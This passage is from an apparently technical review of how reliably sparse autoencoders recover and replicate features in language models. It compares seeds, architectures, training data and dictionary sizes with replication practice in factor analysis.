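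On one measure, even the strict baselines scored close to the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single feature that best identified a concept, such as a review's sentiment or a text's language. With about 225 active features, that feature's accuracy was 0.70 in both the ordinary SAE and the frozen-decoder version, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. They attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random features a few will correlate with almost any concept. Guilford's rotations had a similar problem, because the analyst could choose from many possibilities after seeing the data.

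An SAE can also reconstruct its input well while recovering few of the true features. In an artificial test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, one SAE variant explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three variants recovered 7–9%, mostly the frequent ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

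### Shared initial weights

A shared seed could produce false replication in the frozen-decoder SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, who did not measure whether features reappear. Two of these SAEs with the same seed would have identical dictionaries and an average cosine of 1, although neither had learned any of its directions. With different seeds, their best matches would have cosines of around 0.09.

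Ordinary training could produce a milder version of this. If two vectors start at the same point and each ends with a cosine of 0.84 to it, their cosine with each other will be about 0.84², or 0.71, even if they moved in unrelated directions. They would count as a match at the usual threshold. Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen version because they observed that decoder vectors stay near their initial values while the training loss levels off early.

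This probably helped Nikita Balagansky and colleagues match SAE features between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, because the Gemma Scope SAEs they used had all started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose discovered. Nobody has shown how much of the agreement came from the seed. Some of it could be real, since adjacent layers carry much of the same information.

Retraining the SAEs with different seeds would show whether the matches come from shared initial weights. We can also check without retraining by comparing the features' positions in the two dictionaries. Feature 512 in one SAE should be no more likely to match feature 512 in another than to match any other feature, unless both started from the same vector. If matched pairs share a position far more often than expected by chance, the initial weights are probably responsible.

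Changing the seed removes this cause of agreement but can leave others. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, used the same text in the same order for every seed, so their results can't show whether a feature would still appear if the text or its order changed.

### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

A large dictionary also produces chance findings when a researcher searches it for features related to a particular concept. If none of 32,768 features were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings.

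A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no extra information about the label, here whether a film review is positive. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

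(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It selected 129 features at t = 0.158, so at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 or fewer of the 129 should be false findings on average, though a single run could contain more.

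The assumptions hold only approximately, because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, while SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. A copy therefore differs from its original in more than its link to sentiment, so the true error rate could be above or below 10%.

Enkhbayar also concludes too much from the 75% of features that the method rejected, describing them as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could be genuine and still fail, because it has nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The method might also miss a weak but real link in 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar treats the features with the most negative scores as misleading, although irrelevant features should have negative scores about half the time.

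The method can support the claim that most of the selected features are associated with sentiment in these reviews, beyond what the other features already predict. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, this doesn't establish that the network uses them. It also doesn't establish that the network learned them, since a feature that responded to the word "terrible" in a network with random weights might also be selected. Running the same selection on a Pythia-70M with random weights would show how many of the 129 discoveries depend on training.

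## Replication across random seeds

Retraining an SAE with a new seed tests whether training produces the same features again from the same network and text. Because both runs use the same data, it can't reveal an unrepresentative sample, as repeating a factor analysis with new people can.

The nearest equivalent in factor analysis is repeating a calculation from different starting values. Some rotation methods turn the axes in small steps and can stop at a position that scores better than all nearby ones but isn't the best overall. Analysts therefore start from many random positions and keep the solution with the best score. This works when one solution scores better than the others, but many different SAE dictionaries may fit about equally well.

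Suppose every activation is one of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, A, B or C, all equally common. The SAE has only two features, can use one at a time, and has no constant b. One run may learn A and B, and another B and C. Both reconstruct two-thirds of the activations perfectly and miss the rest, so their errors are equal. If A were twice as common as each of the others, every dictionary with the lowest possible error would contain A, and the seed would affect only the other feature.

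Three studies have compared seeds on language models in detail. All three varied only the initial weights and kept the text in the same order. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, confirmed this for the study by Song and colleagues by inspecting the study's code.

### Features shared between two runs

The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B depends on their strict rule that both encoder and decoder must match. Their research group, EleutherAI, explained in an earlier blog post that it used a cosine threshold of 0.7 because this excluded over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder pairings differed.

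On the smaller Pythia-160M, two 32,768-feature SAEs shared 42% of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and in a typical one, about 35% of the features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, about 1% of features (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of the eight. The actual share was 35%, so features must differ greatly in how often they reappear. The share of unique features fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that reaches zero. But nine runs are too few to show that some features would never reappear, because a feature that only one run in ten learns has a 43% chance of being absent from eight others.

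Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 in the test of distinguishing active from inactive passages. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, so an auditor with only the second SAE would have had no single feature for this pattern. On average, though, features found in more runs had better explanations, so the Supreme Court feature isn't typical of the unmatched ones.

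### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues turned these differences between features into a measurement. Using their 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, they estimated for every feature

reappearance probability = runs with a match / other runs

At the usual matching threshold of 0.7, a feature had a match in about 75% of the 95 other runs on average. With cut-offs of 95% for stable features and 5% for unstable ones, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have had matches in about 60% of the other runs on average to give the overall figure, so a large part of the dictionary recurs in other runs, but not reliably.

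These labels depend on how many runs are compared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other runs, and found that 64% of features were stable in a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M. A feature with a 0.8 probability of reappearing in a run would pass that test 64% of the time, but Gerasimov and colleagues would almost never call it stable. The 64% and the 52% are therefore not comparable, even though both studies used the same cosine threshold.

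The shares of stable and unstable features also vary with the network. In the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in one large dictionary on Pythia-160M. Their results differ even for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size. Another comparison gave 45% stable and 8% unstable features, so differences of a few percentage points probably mean little.

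Longer training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%, even though the longest runs used ten times as many tokens as the main ones. The stable share was still rising, but more and more slowly.

To compare how much stable and unstable features contribute, the researchers masked features by setting their activations to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while masking a quarter as many stable ones lowered it substantially. The result was similar when they fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Since the four-to-one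 ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency, unstable features must also contribute less each time they are active.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants a compact description of what the layer usually does, but less so for an audit, because both measures average over ordinary text. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 can barely affect an average, even if it completely changes the model's answer on that token. Measuring a feature's effect only where it is active would better test whether an auditor can ignore it.

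Among features with good automated explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to the phrase "no longer". Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups in 88 of 100 cases. Most unstable features in GPT-2 therefore seem to respond to fragments of spelling, but the Supreme Court feature in Pythia shows that whether an SAE learns something more specific can also depend on the seed.

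### Frequency and stability

Behind the average cosine of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, similarity rose steadily with how often a feature was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

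Their explanation resembles the example with A, B and C. An SAE has too few features to represent everything in the activations, and representing common patterns reduces the error more, so those patterns get features first. In one test, an SAE with 80 features was trained on artificial data with 800 true features in ten groups. The number of SAE features that a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group that was twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. The remaining SAE features went to the rare groups, and different runs could divide them up differently.

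Lim and colleagues seem to contradict this. They tested how well activation frequency separates stable from unstable features using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5, and frequency scored only 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2.

The two studies counted different sets of features, which helps reconcile their results. Lim and colleagues left out every feature with fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million. That would remove the first two rows of the table, where the cosines are lowest. In the remaining rows, the averages differ much less, and individual features vary a lot around them. Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched features that were active more often than features with a match in every run. Very rare features are unlikely to reappear, but above some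 minimum frequency, being common does little to guarantee that a feature will reappear.

Lim and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call neighbor crowding: the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. It scored 0.82, and a combination of six such statistics scored 0.87. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find the isolated features.

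A feature in a crowded region might match more easily because the other dictionary has many vectors nearby. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the features were active. Across tokens, stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best matches and almost no correlation with their second-best matches. So the matches seem to be real counterparts, at least in that they respond to the same text.

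The predictor could save a lot of computing, since all six of its statistics come from a single run. When fitted on Pythia-70M, it worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 with the statistics rescaled to fit that model, but 0.41, worse than guessing, without rescaling. Researchers using it on a new family of models would still need a few extra seeds to check that it worked.

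### Whether ReLU or TopK is more stable

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their best TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for ReLU, and on Gemma 2 2B the figures were 0.79 and 0.57. (They also cite the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B as a result for standard ReLU SAEs, but it came from a TopK SAE.)

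The studies' different measures probably aren't enough to explain the conflict. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of ReLU features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. Even if all other comparisons gave zero, the average would be 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.54, which is above 0.47. One-to-one matching could lower this figure, but only if many features shared the same match. It is more likely that the ReLU SAEs themselves were different.

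Inactive features are the most plausible explanation for the conflict. If a feature is never active, the reconstruction loss doesn't update its decoder vector, which may stay close to its random starting point and match nothing in the other run. Song and colleagues report many inactive features in their ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, and the distribution of its cosines peaked near zero. If active features had an average cosine of 0.8 and inactive ones 0.1, a dictionary with about half its features inactive would average 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, added a training term that revives inactive features. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose also suggested inactive features may explain part of the conflict.

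This effect was large in an experiment by Lim and colleagues. In their TopK SAE with k = 256, 69% of the features were never active. Only 3.4% of all features were stable, compared with about 16% of the live ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) addresses the problem by counting a feature as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder is above 0.1.

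Tuning may also have favoured TopK. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of SAE its highest agreement between runs. For TopK on Pythia-160M, they chose k = 20, the lowest value they tried, and low values of k favour stability. On GPT-2, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50% when Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80. For ReLU on Pythia-160M, the best setting was the strongest sparsity penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have increased agreement further.

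Reconstruction quality complicates the comparison on GPT-2, because ReLU SAEs explain less variance with the same number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues report these results:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
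| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU is a variant in which each feature learns its own threshold for being active. The second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, and ReLU is still clearly more stable, though it uses almost three times as many features per token.

On GPT-2, ReLU features seem to be more reproducible as long as most of them are alive. The large gap in the other direction on Pythia-160M is probably due more to inactive features than to ReLU itself. It isn't clear whether the same is true of the smaller gap on Gemma 2 2B, because Song and colleagues give only averages there. Rankings can also change between networks within the same study. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M, close to ReLU, but 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, not far behind TopK. Settling the question would require a comparison that counts only live features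 and matches the SAEs on explained variance.

### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also tried to design more stable SAEs. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, in which every decoder vector has to be a weighted average of representative activations, sometimes with a small deviation. They found the representative activations using k-means, which sorts data into clusters and returns the centre of each. The resulting dictionaries agreed better between runs than ordinary ones.

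Brzozowski and Chung trace this agreement to the starting point. Both archetypal runs began with the cluster centres as their decoder vectors, so their dictionaries were identical before training. The ordinary SAEs they were compared with had started from different random vectors. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting point and got these results (the explained variance is for Pythia-160M):

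| SAE | Average cosine, image model | Average cosine, Pythia-160M | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.76 | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.93 | 0.89 | 91% |

Ordinary TopK SAEs were more stable than archetypal SAEs when Brzozowski and Chung started both types from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine between nearest neighbours had risen from about 0.12 to 0.65 for archetypal SAEs, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it had reached 0.83.

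They distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start out different become more alike. Only stabilization shows that the data lead different runs to the same features. Plotting agreement throughout training separates the two, since runs that start out identical can agree at the end without having converged.

The experiments used one set of hyperparameters, a single layer of one language model and images of a single class, rabbits, so archetypal SAEs may do better in other settings. A k-means initialization is also less arbitrary than a shared random one, because the centres come from the data. If k-means gave similar centres with a new seed or a new sample of text, some of the agreement between runs would reflect the data. Repeating the clustering for each run would test this.

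### Ordered features and better encoders

Some SAEs order their features. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one design in which the first few features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then a longer list must do so, and so on. Ordering can raise agreement only by changing which directions the SAE learns, for example by making it cover broad patterns first, because matching already ignores the order in which features are listed.

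Evidence is mixed on whether training an SAE to work at several sparsity levels or dictionary sizes makes its features replicate better across seeds. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to work with several values of k, had 72% stable and 3% unstable features on GPT-2, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. Its explained variance was only slightly lower, at 87.6%. But Song and colleagues found that Matryoshka BatchTopK, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, did worse than the same SAE without nesting. The average cosine was 0.63 instead of 0.77 on Pythia-160M, and 0.58 instead of 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

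Other methods change the encoder. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, requires the dot product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder vector to be 1. This raised agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, the resulting dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six types of SAE, and the feature activations were 35.9% more consistent.

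An average of six types is easy to beat if some of them perform poorly. Song and colleagues tested seven types on Pythia-160M, and an ordinary TopK SAE scored 26% above their average. The improvement in activations is more interesting, because Nelson and colleagues found that two runs can learn similar dictionaries and still activate different features on the same text.

### Ensembles and pooled features

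It is also possible to accept that single runs differ and combine several of them. The simplest ensemble puts all the features from m runs into one large dictionary. If a feature has a reappearance probability of p and the runs are independent, the chance that a new ensemble contains a match for it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.2 and eight runs, the probability of a match is 0.83. Two ensembles can therefore share many features that two single SAEs usually would not, even though the individual SAEs are no more stable. Features with p = 0.02 would still have a match only 15% of the time, and the combined dictionary is eight times as large, with many near-duplicates.

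Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, merged duplicates (those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After training on only about 2 million tokens, the SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its explanations were slightly better (0.85 compared with 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests of editing concepts. An SAE initialized with the least probable features did worse than one initialized with random vectors and given the same amount of training.

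The new SAE looks stable partly because its features were chosen for having reappeared. With only four source runs, for instance, some features will score highly by luck. A cleaner test would be to build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the finished SAEs. Selecting features this way also discards ones like the feature for Supreme Court citations, if few runs learn them. An auditor looking for rare behaviour might do better to keep the whole pool and record each feature's reappearance probability next to its explanation.

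### When a constraint repeats an artefact

Any attempt to engineer stability faces the objection that a strong enough constraint can make any result repeat. An SAE that returned the same dictionary whatever its data would be perfectly stable. Factor analysts know a milder case from principal components, where the first component must explain as much variance as possible and each later one as much as possible of the rest. This rule fixes the axes for almost any data, so every analyst who applies it to the same table gets the same components. Their agreement comes from the rule, so it is no evidence that the first component is an ability.

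One reply is that every SAE is constrained, since without sparsity the dictionary could be almost anything. A constraint should then be judged by how well it suits the data, which reconstruction partly indicates. With the same starting point, the archetypal constraint lowered explained variance on Pythia-160M from 91% to 76%, which suggests that it excluded directions needed for reconstruction. Pooling barely lowered explained variance. However, good reconstruction can't rule out an artefact, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

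Researchers can also apply the same method to an untrained network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with ordinary TopK SAEs. If ordered or pooled features reappeared just as reliably there, the method or the text would be enough to explain their stability. If they reappeared much less often, the constraint alone could not explain the agreement.

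## New data and the number of features extracted

Researchers who retrain an SAE with a new seed usually keep the same training text and dictionary size. A feature that reappears under those conditions might still disappear if the SAE were trained on different text or had a dictionary twice as large. Factor analysts make similar choices when they decide how many people to test and how many factors to extract.

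### Splitting a sample in half

The easiest way to get new data is to split an existing sample. Osborne and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *Replication Analysis in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, recommend splitting it at random and extracting the same number of factors from each half. Each question should have its largest loading on the same factor in both halves, and the two loadings should be similar in size. A difference of 0.20 or more is a warning sign. They prefer comparing loadings this way to using a congruence coefficient, which ignores how large the loadings are.

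Osborne and Fitzpatrick's example is a 13-question survey about identifying with school, which 1,908 people at US community colleges answered. With two factors, the number earlier research suggested, 12 of the 13 questions passed, and their loadings differed by at most 0.10. With three factors, three questions moved to a different factor. With four, they count ten failures.

Some of those ten failures occurred because they matched factors by number across the two halves, although the order of factors is arbitrary. Five questions that belonged to factor 1 in the first half all belonged to factor 2 in the second. If we instead pair the factors so that as many questions as possible stay together, six questions fail, which is still much worse than one. In the second half, one of the four factors depends mostly on a single question about finding school boring, which has a loading of 0.99.

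They also repeated the two-factor analysis on two random samples of 100 people. Two questions failed, but neither was the one that had failed in the large halves, so a researcher with only the small samples would have deleted two good questions and kept the bad one.

### How many people a factor analysis needs

Psychologists have proposed many fixed rules for sample size, such as at least 100, 200 or 250 people, or 3 to 10 people per test. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (1999), MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues reject all these rules because the number of people needed depends on the tests and the factors. They cite a study that recovered the factors of a 16-scale personality questionnaire from only 48 people.

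The factor model assumes that the leftovers in e are uncorrelated. Even if that is true of the population, they will correlate slightly by chance in a sample. This distorts the correlations between tests more when the tests have low communality, which is the share of a test's variance that the common factors explain. With 100 people, a chance correlation of 0.10 is typical. Suppose two tests have loadings of 0.8 on one factor, so their communalities are 0.64 and their leftovers have a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance correlation adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.036, to a true correlation of 0.64, an error of about 6%. If the loadings are 0.5, it adds 0.075 to a true correlation of 0.25, an error of 30%.

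MacCallum and colleagues tested this reasoning on 3,600 artificial samples. With three factors and high (0.6 to 0.8) or mixed (0.2 to 0.8) communalities, 60 people were enough for an average congruence of 0.92 with the true factors. With seven factors among 20 tests, the same communalities required 100 people. With seven factors and low communalities (0.2 to 0.4), even 400 were too few.

Real studies may need more people than the simulations did, because the simulations always extracted the correct number of factors and rotated them toward the true ones, which raises congruence by itself.

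### How much text a sparse autoencoder needs

By similar reasoning, the total number of tokens may be a poor guide to whether an SAE has enough data. A feature active on one token in 100,000 has about 50 examples in 5 million tokens and 5,000 in 500 million, while a feature for commas has plenty of examples in both.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. Strict matches meet the encoder-and-decoder rule that Paulo and Belrose used, and the last column gives matches without that rule's cosine threshold. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch.

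| Activations | ReLU, strict matches | BatchTopK, strict matches | BatchTopK, same partner at any cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% | 83.5% |

Reconstruction needed much less data. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. On a scale where 1 means nothing is lost, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored on average only 0.007 lower than those trained on 500 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well while sharing very few features.

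The match rates are harder to interpret without a comparison between two runs of 500 million activations. If two such runs shared only 35% of their features, a match rate of 29% would be close to the maximum. An overlap that low is plausible, since Paulo and Belrose found only 42% overlap between SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with identical text.

The smaller runs may also have had less training. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but they also report using each activation only once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps, compared with about 244,000 steps for 500 million.

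Another possible problem is that the runs started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen by chance. If the runs did share starting weights, the smaller ones may resemble early stages of the full run. More training would then make them more similar to it, even if a run with new starting weights would end up with different features.

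These runs also drew their activations from the same stream of web text as the full run, so they don't test the effect of new data the way a split sample does. Training two SAEs with different seeds on separate halves of the text would be a closer equivalent. Braun and colleagues did something similar, since their seed changed both the text sample and the starting weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, that study and one other found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2. The SAEs were small and used ReLU, but the result suggests that a new sample from the same source need not change the features much.

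### Changing the source of the text

A different kind of text could have a larger effect. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that features are unstable when the training text is unfamiliar to the language model. They therefore had each model generate text and trained SAEs on it. For comparison, they used three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text the Pythia models had not been tuned on. They trained SAEs with two different seeds on each text and counted the features that matched between seeds at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

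| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61% | 13% |

The source can clearly matter, since the overlap on the larger model was more than twice as high with its own text as with FLAN. But familiarity doesn't explain all the results. When Cho and colleagues compared the models' own text with two collections of web text, it gave the lowest overlap in four of five models. They suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models know. With only two seeds per text, some of the smaller differences could also be noise.

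All of these comparisons use different seeds but the same training text, so they don't show whether web text and instructions lead to the same features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs trained on two text collections, using Pythia-70M. Individual features differed, but the spaces they spanned looked similar. However, one SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and the other on 8.2 billion, and they used different values of k, so the text may not have caused the differences.

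Four runs, with two seeds on each of two texts and everything else equal, would give a clearer answer. If features matched as often across texts as across seeds on one text, the choice of text would not matter much. A much lower match rate across texts would mean that many features depend on the text used.

### How many factors to keep

Analysts who have enough data still have to choose the number of factors. A popular rule is to keep as many factors as the correlation table has eigenvalues above 1. Henry Kaiser, who had also devised varimax, proposed it in 1960. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one principal component explains, on a scale where a single test has a variance of 1. In the earlier example with two verbal and two spatial tests, the eigenvalues are 1.64, 1.36, 0.64 and 0.36, so the rule correctly gives two factors.

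The rule often keeps too many factors in real samples, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1. If 100 people take 20 unrelated tests, about nine eigenvalues will exceed 1, and the largest will be about 2. Horn's parallel analysis corrects for this by generating random data with the same number of people and tests. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the eigenvalue in the same position in the random data. Suppose the first four eigenvalues are 5.1, 2.6, 1.4 and 1.2 in the real data and 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 in the random data. Parallel analysis keeps two factors, while Kaiser's rule keeps at least four.

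Neither method can be used to choose the size of an SAE's dictionary. A layer with 768 neurons has only 768 eigenvalues, but its SAE may have 16,384 features. Parallel analysis also corrects for small samples, but with a billion tokens the eigenvalues of random data would all be almost exactly 1. A random comparison could still be useful. Researchers could generate artificial activations with the same correlations as the real ones but no sparse structure, train SAEs of several sizes on both, and check whether extra features reduce the error more on the real activations.

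Extracting too many factors tends to produce some that rest on one or two questions and fail to replicate, like the factor for finding school boring. Extracting too few leaves out some factors or merges them. If verbal and spatial ability are correlated, for instance, a single extracted factor will look like a general ability. That merged factor may replicate very well, so splitting the sample is better at detecting when too many factors have been extracted than when too few have.

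### Feature splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three base64 features, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded ordinary text. An auditor who looked for the broad feature in the larger SAE would find only its parts, even though the broad feature had not been wrong.

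Sometimes a general feature survives but stops activating on some inputs that fit its explanation, which researchers call absorption. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, alongside a feature for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But if the decoder vector for "lion" already includes the starts-with-L direction, the SAE can reconstruct the word with one active feature instead of two, and the general feature stays off.

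Absorption probably isn't the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training, whereas the differences between seeds decrease. The ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B fit this pattern, since they had more absorption and more matched features when trained on more data.

### What a larger dictionary adds

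A larger dictionary could contain new information or only divide the old information more finely. To tell which, Leask and colleagues extended the test behind the 0.7 threshold into a method called SAE stitching. It sorts the larger SAE's features into novel features, which have no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and reconstruction features, which do. The novel features are added to the smaller SAE, and the reconstruction features replace their counterparts. By alternating these two steps, they converted an SAE with 768 features into one with 12,288, and both steps lowered the error on average.

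The novel features are evidence that the smaller SAE was missing information. For example, on text where the "make sure" feature was active, the squared error of the SAE with 768 features rose from 2.70 to 3.29. The error rose half as much in the SAE with 1,536 features, which had learned that feature.

The reconstruction features raise a different problem. Some of them combine several features from the smaller SAE, as a feature for blue squares combines "blue" and "square". If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features are enough, but training for sparsity encourages a larger dictionary to learn all nine combinations.

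### Decomposing "Einstein"

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-features to rebuild each of 49,152 features from GPT-2. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

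Many of the other decompositions also made sense. Given explanations of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, so the larger dictionary seems to be built partly from the features of smaller ones.

Factor analysts do something similar when they analyse the correlations among factors. Verbal and spatial ability might both load on a general ability, but that doesn't make verbal ability just a mixture of broader abilities. Likewise, "Einstein" could still be a feature in its own right. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. A network that has learned facts about Einstein in particular may well need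 a direction for him, and its overlap with "scientist" would then reflect a similarity between the two concepts.

### When recovery and replication part

Researchers know how many features artificial data contains, so they can see what happens when the dictionary is the wrong size. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations, each from eight equally common features, and trained TopK SAEs that were too large or too small. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between learned and true features, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between the features learned in two runs.

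| True features | SAE features | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to selection ambiguity. An SAE with spare capacity can learn several vectors that fit the same true feature about equally well, and different runs may learn different ones.

Part of the gap also comes from what each average covers. Recovery is averaged over 80 pairs, one for each true feature, while agreement is averaged over all 160 learned features. If both runs recovered every true feature with a cosine of 0.95 and their errors were unrelated, those 80 features would have an average cosine of about 0.90 between runs. The other 80, the surplus features, would then need to average only 0.64 to bring agreement down to 0.77, so most of the disagreement could be among them. An auditor who saw only the 0.77 might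 distrust a dictionary that contained every feature she needed, although she would not know which half to trust. Training more runs could help her tell, because the recovered features should reappear more often than the surplus ones.

The agreement of 0.60 in the second row is more puzzling. If each run had learned 80 of the 800 true features at random, two runs would share only about eight. The result therefore suggests that the SAEs learned similar mixtures of features, or that unrelated vectors match fairly well in this space. A null baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

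In the earlier artificial test, recovery reached 0.97 when the dictionary had the right size, and agreement was about as high. This suggests choosing the dictionary size for a language model by training several runs at each size and looking for a peak in agreement. But Paulo and Belrose found no peak on Pythia-160M. The share of features that two seeds had in common fell as the dictionary grew.

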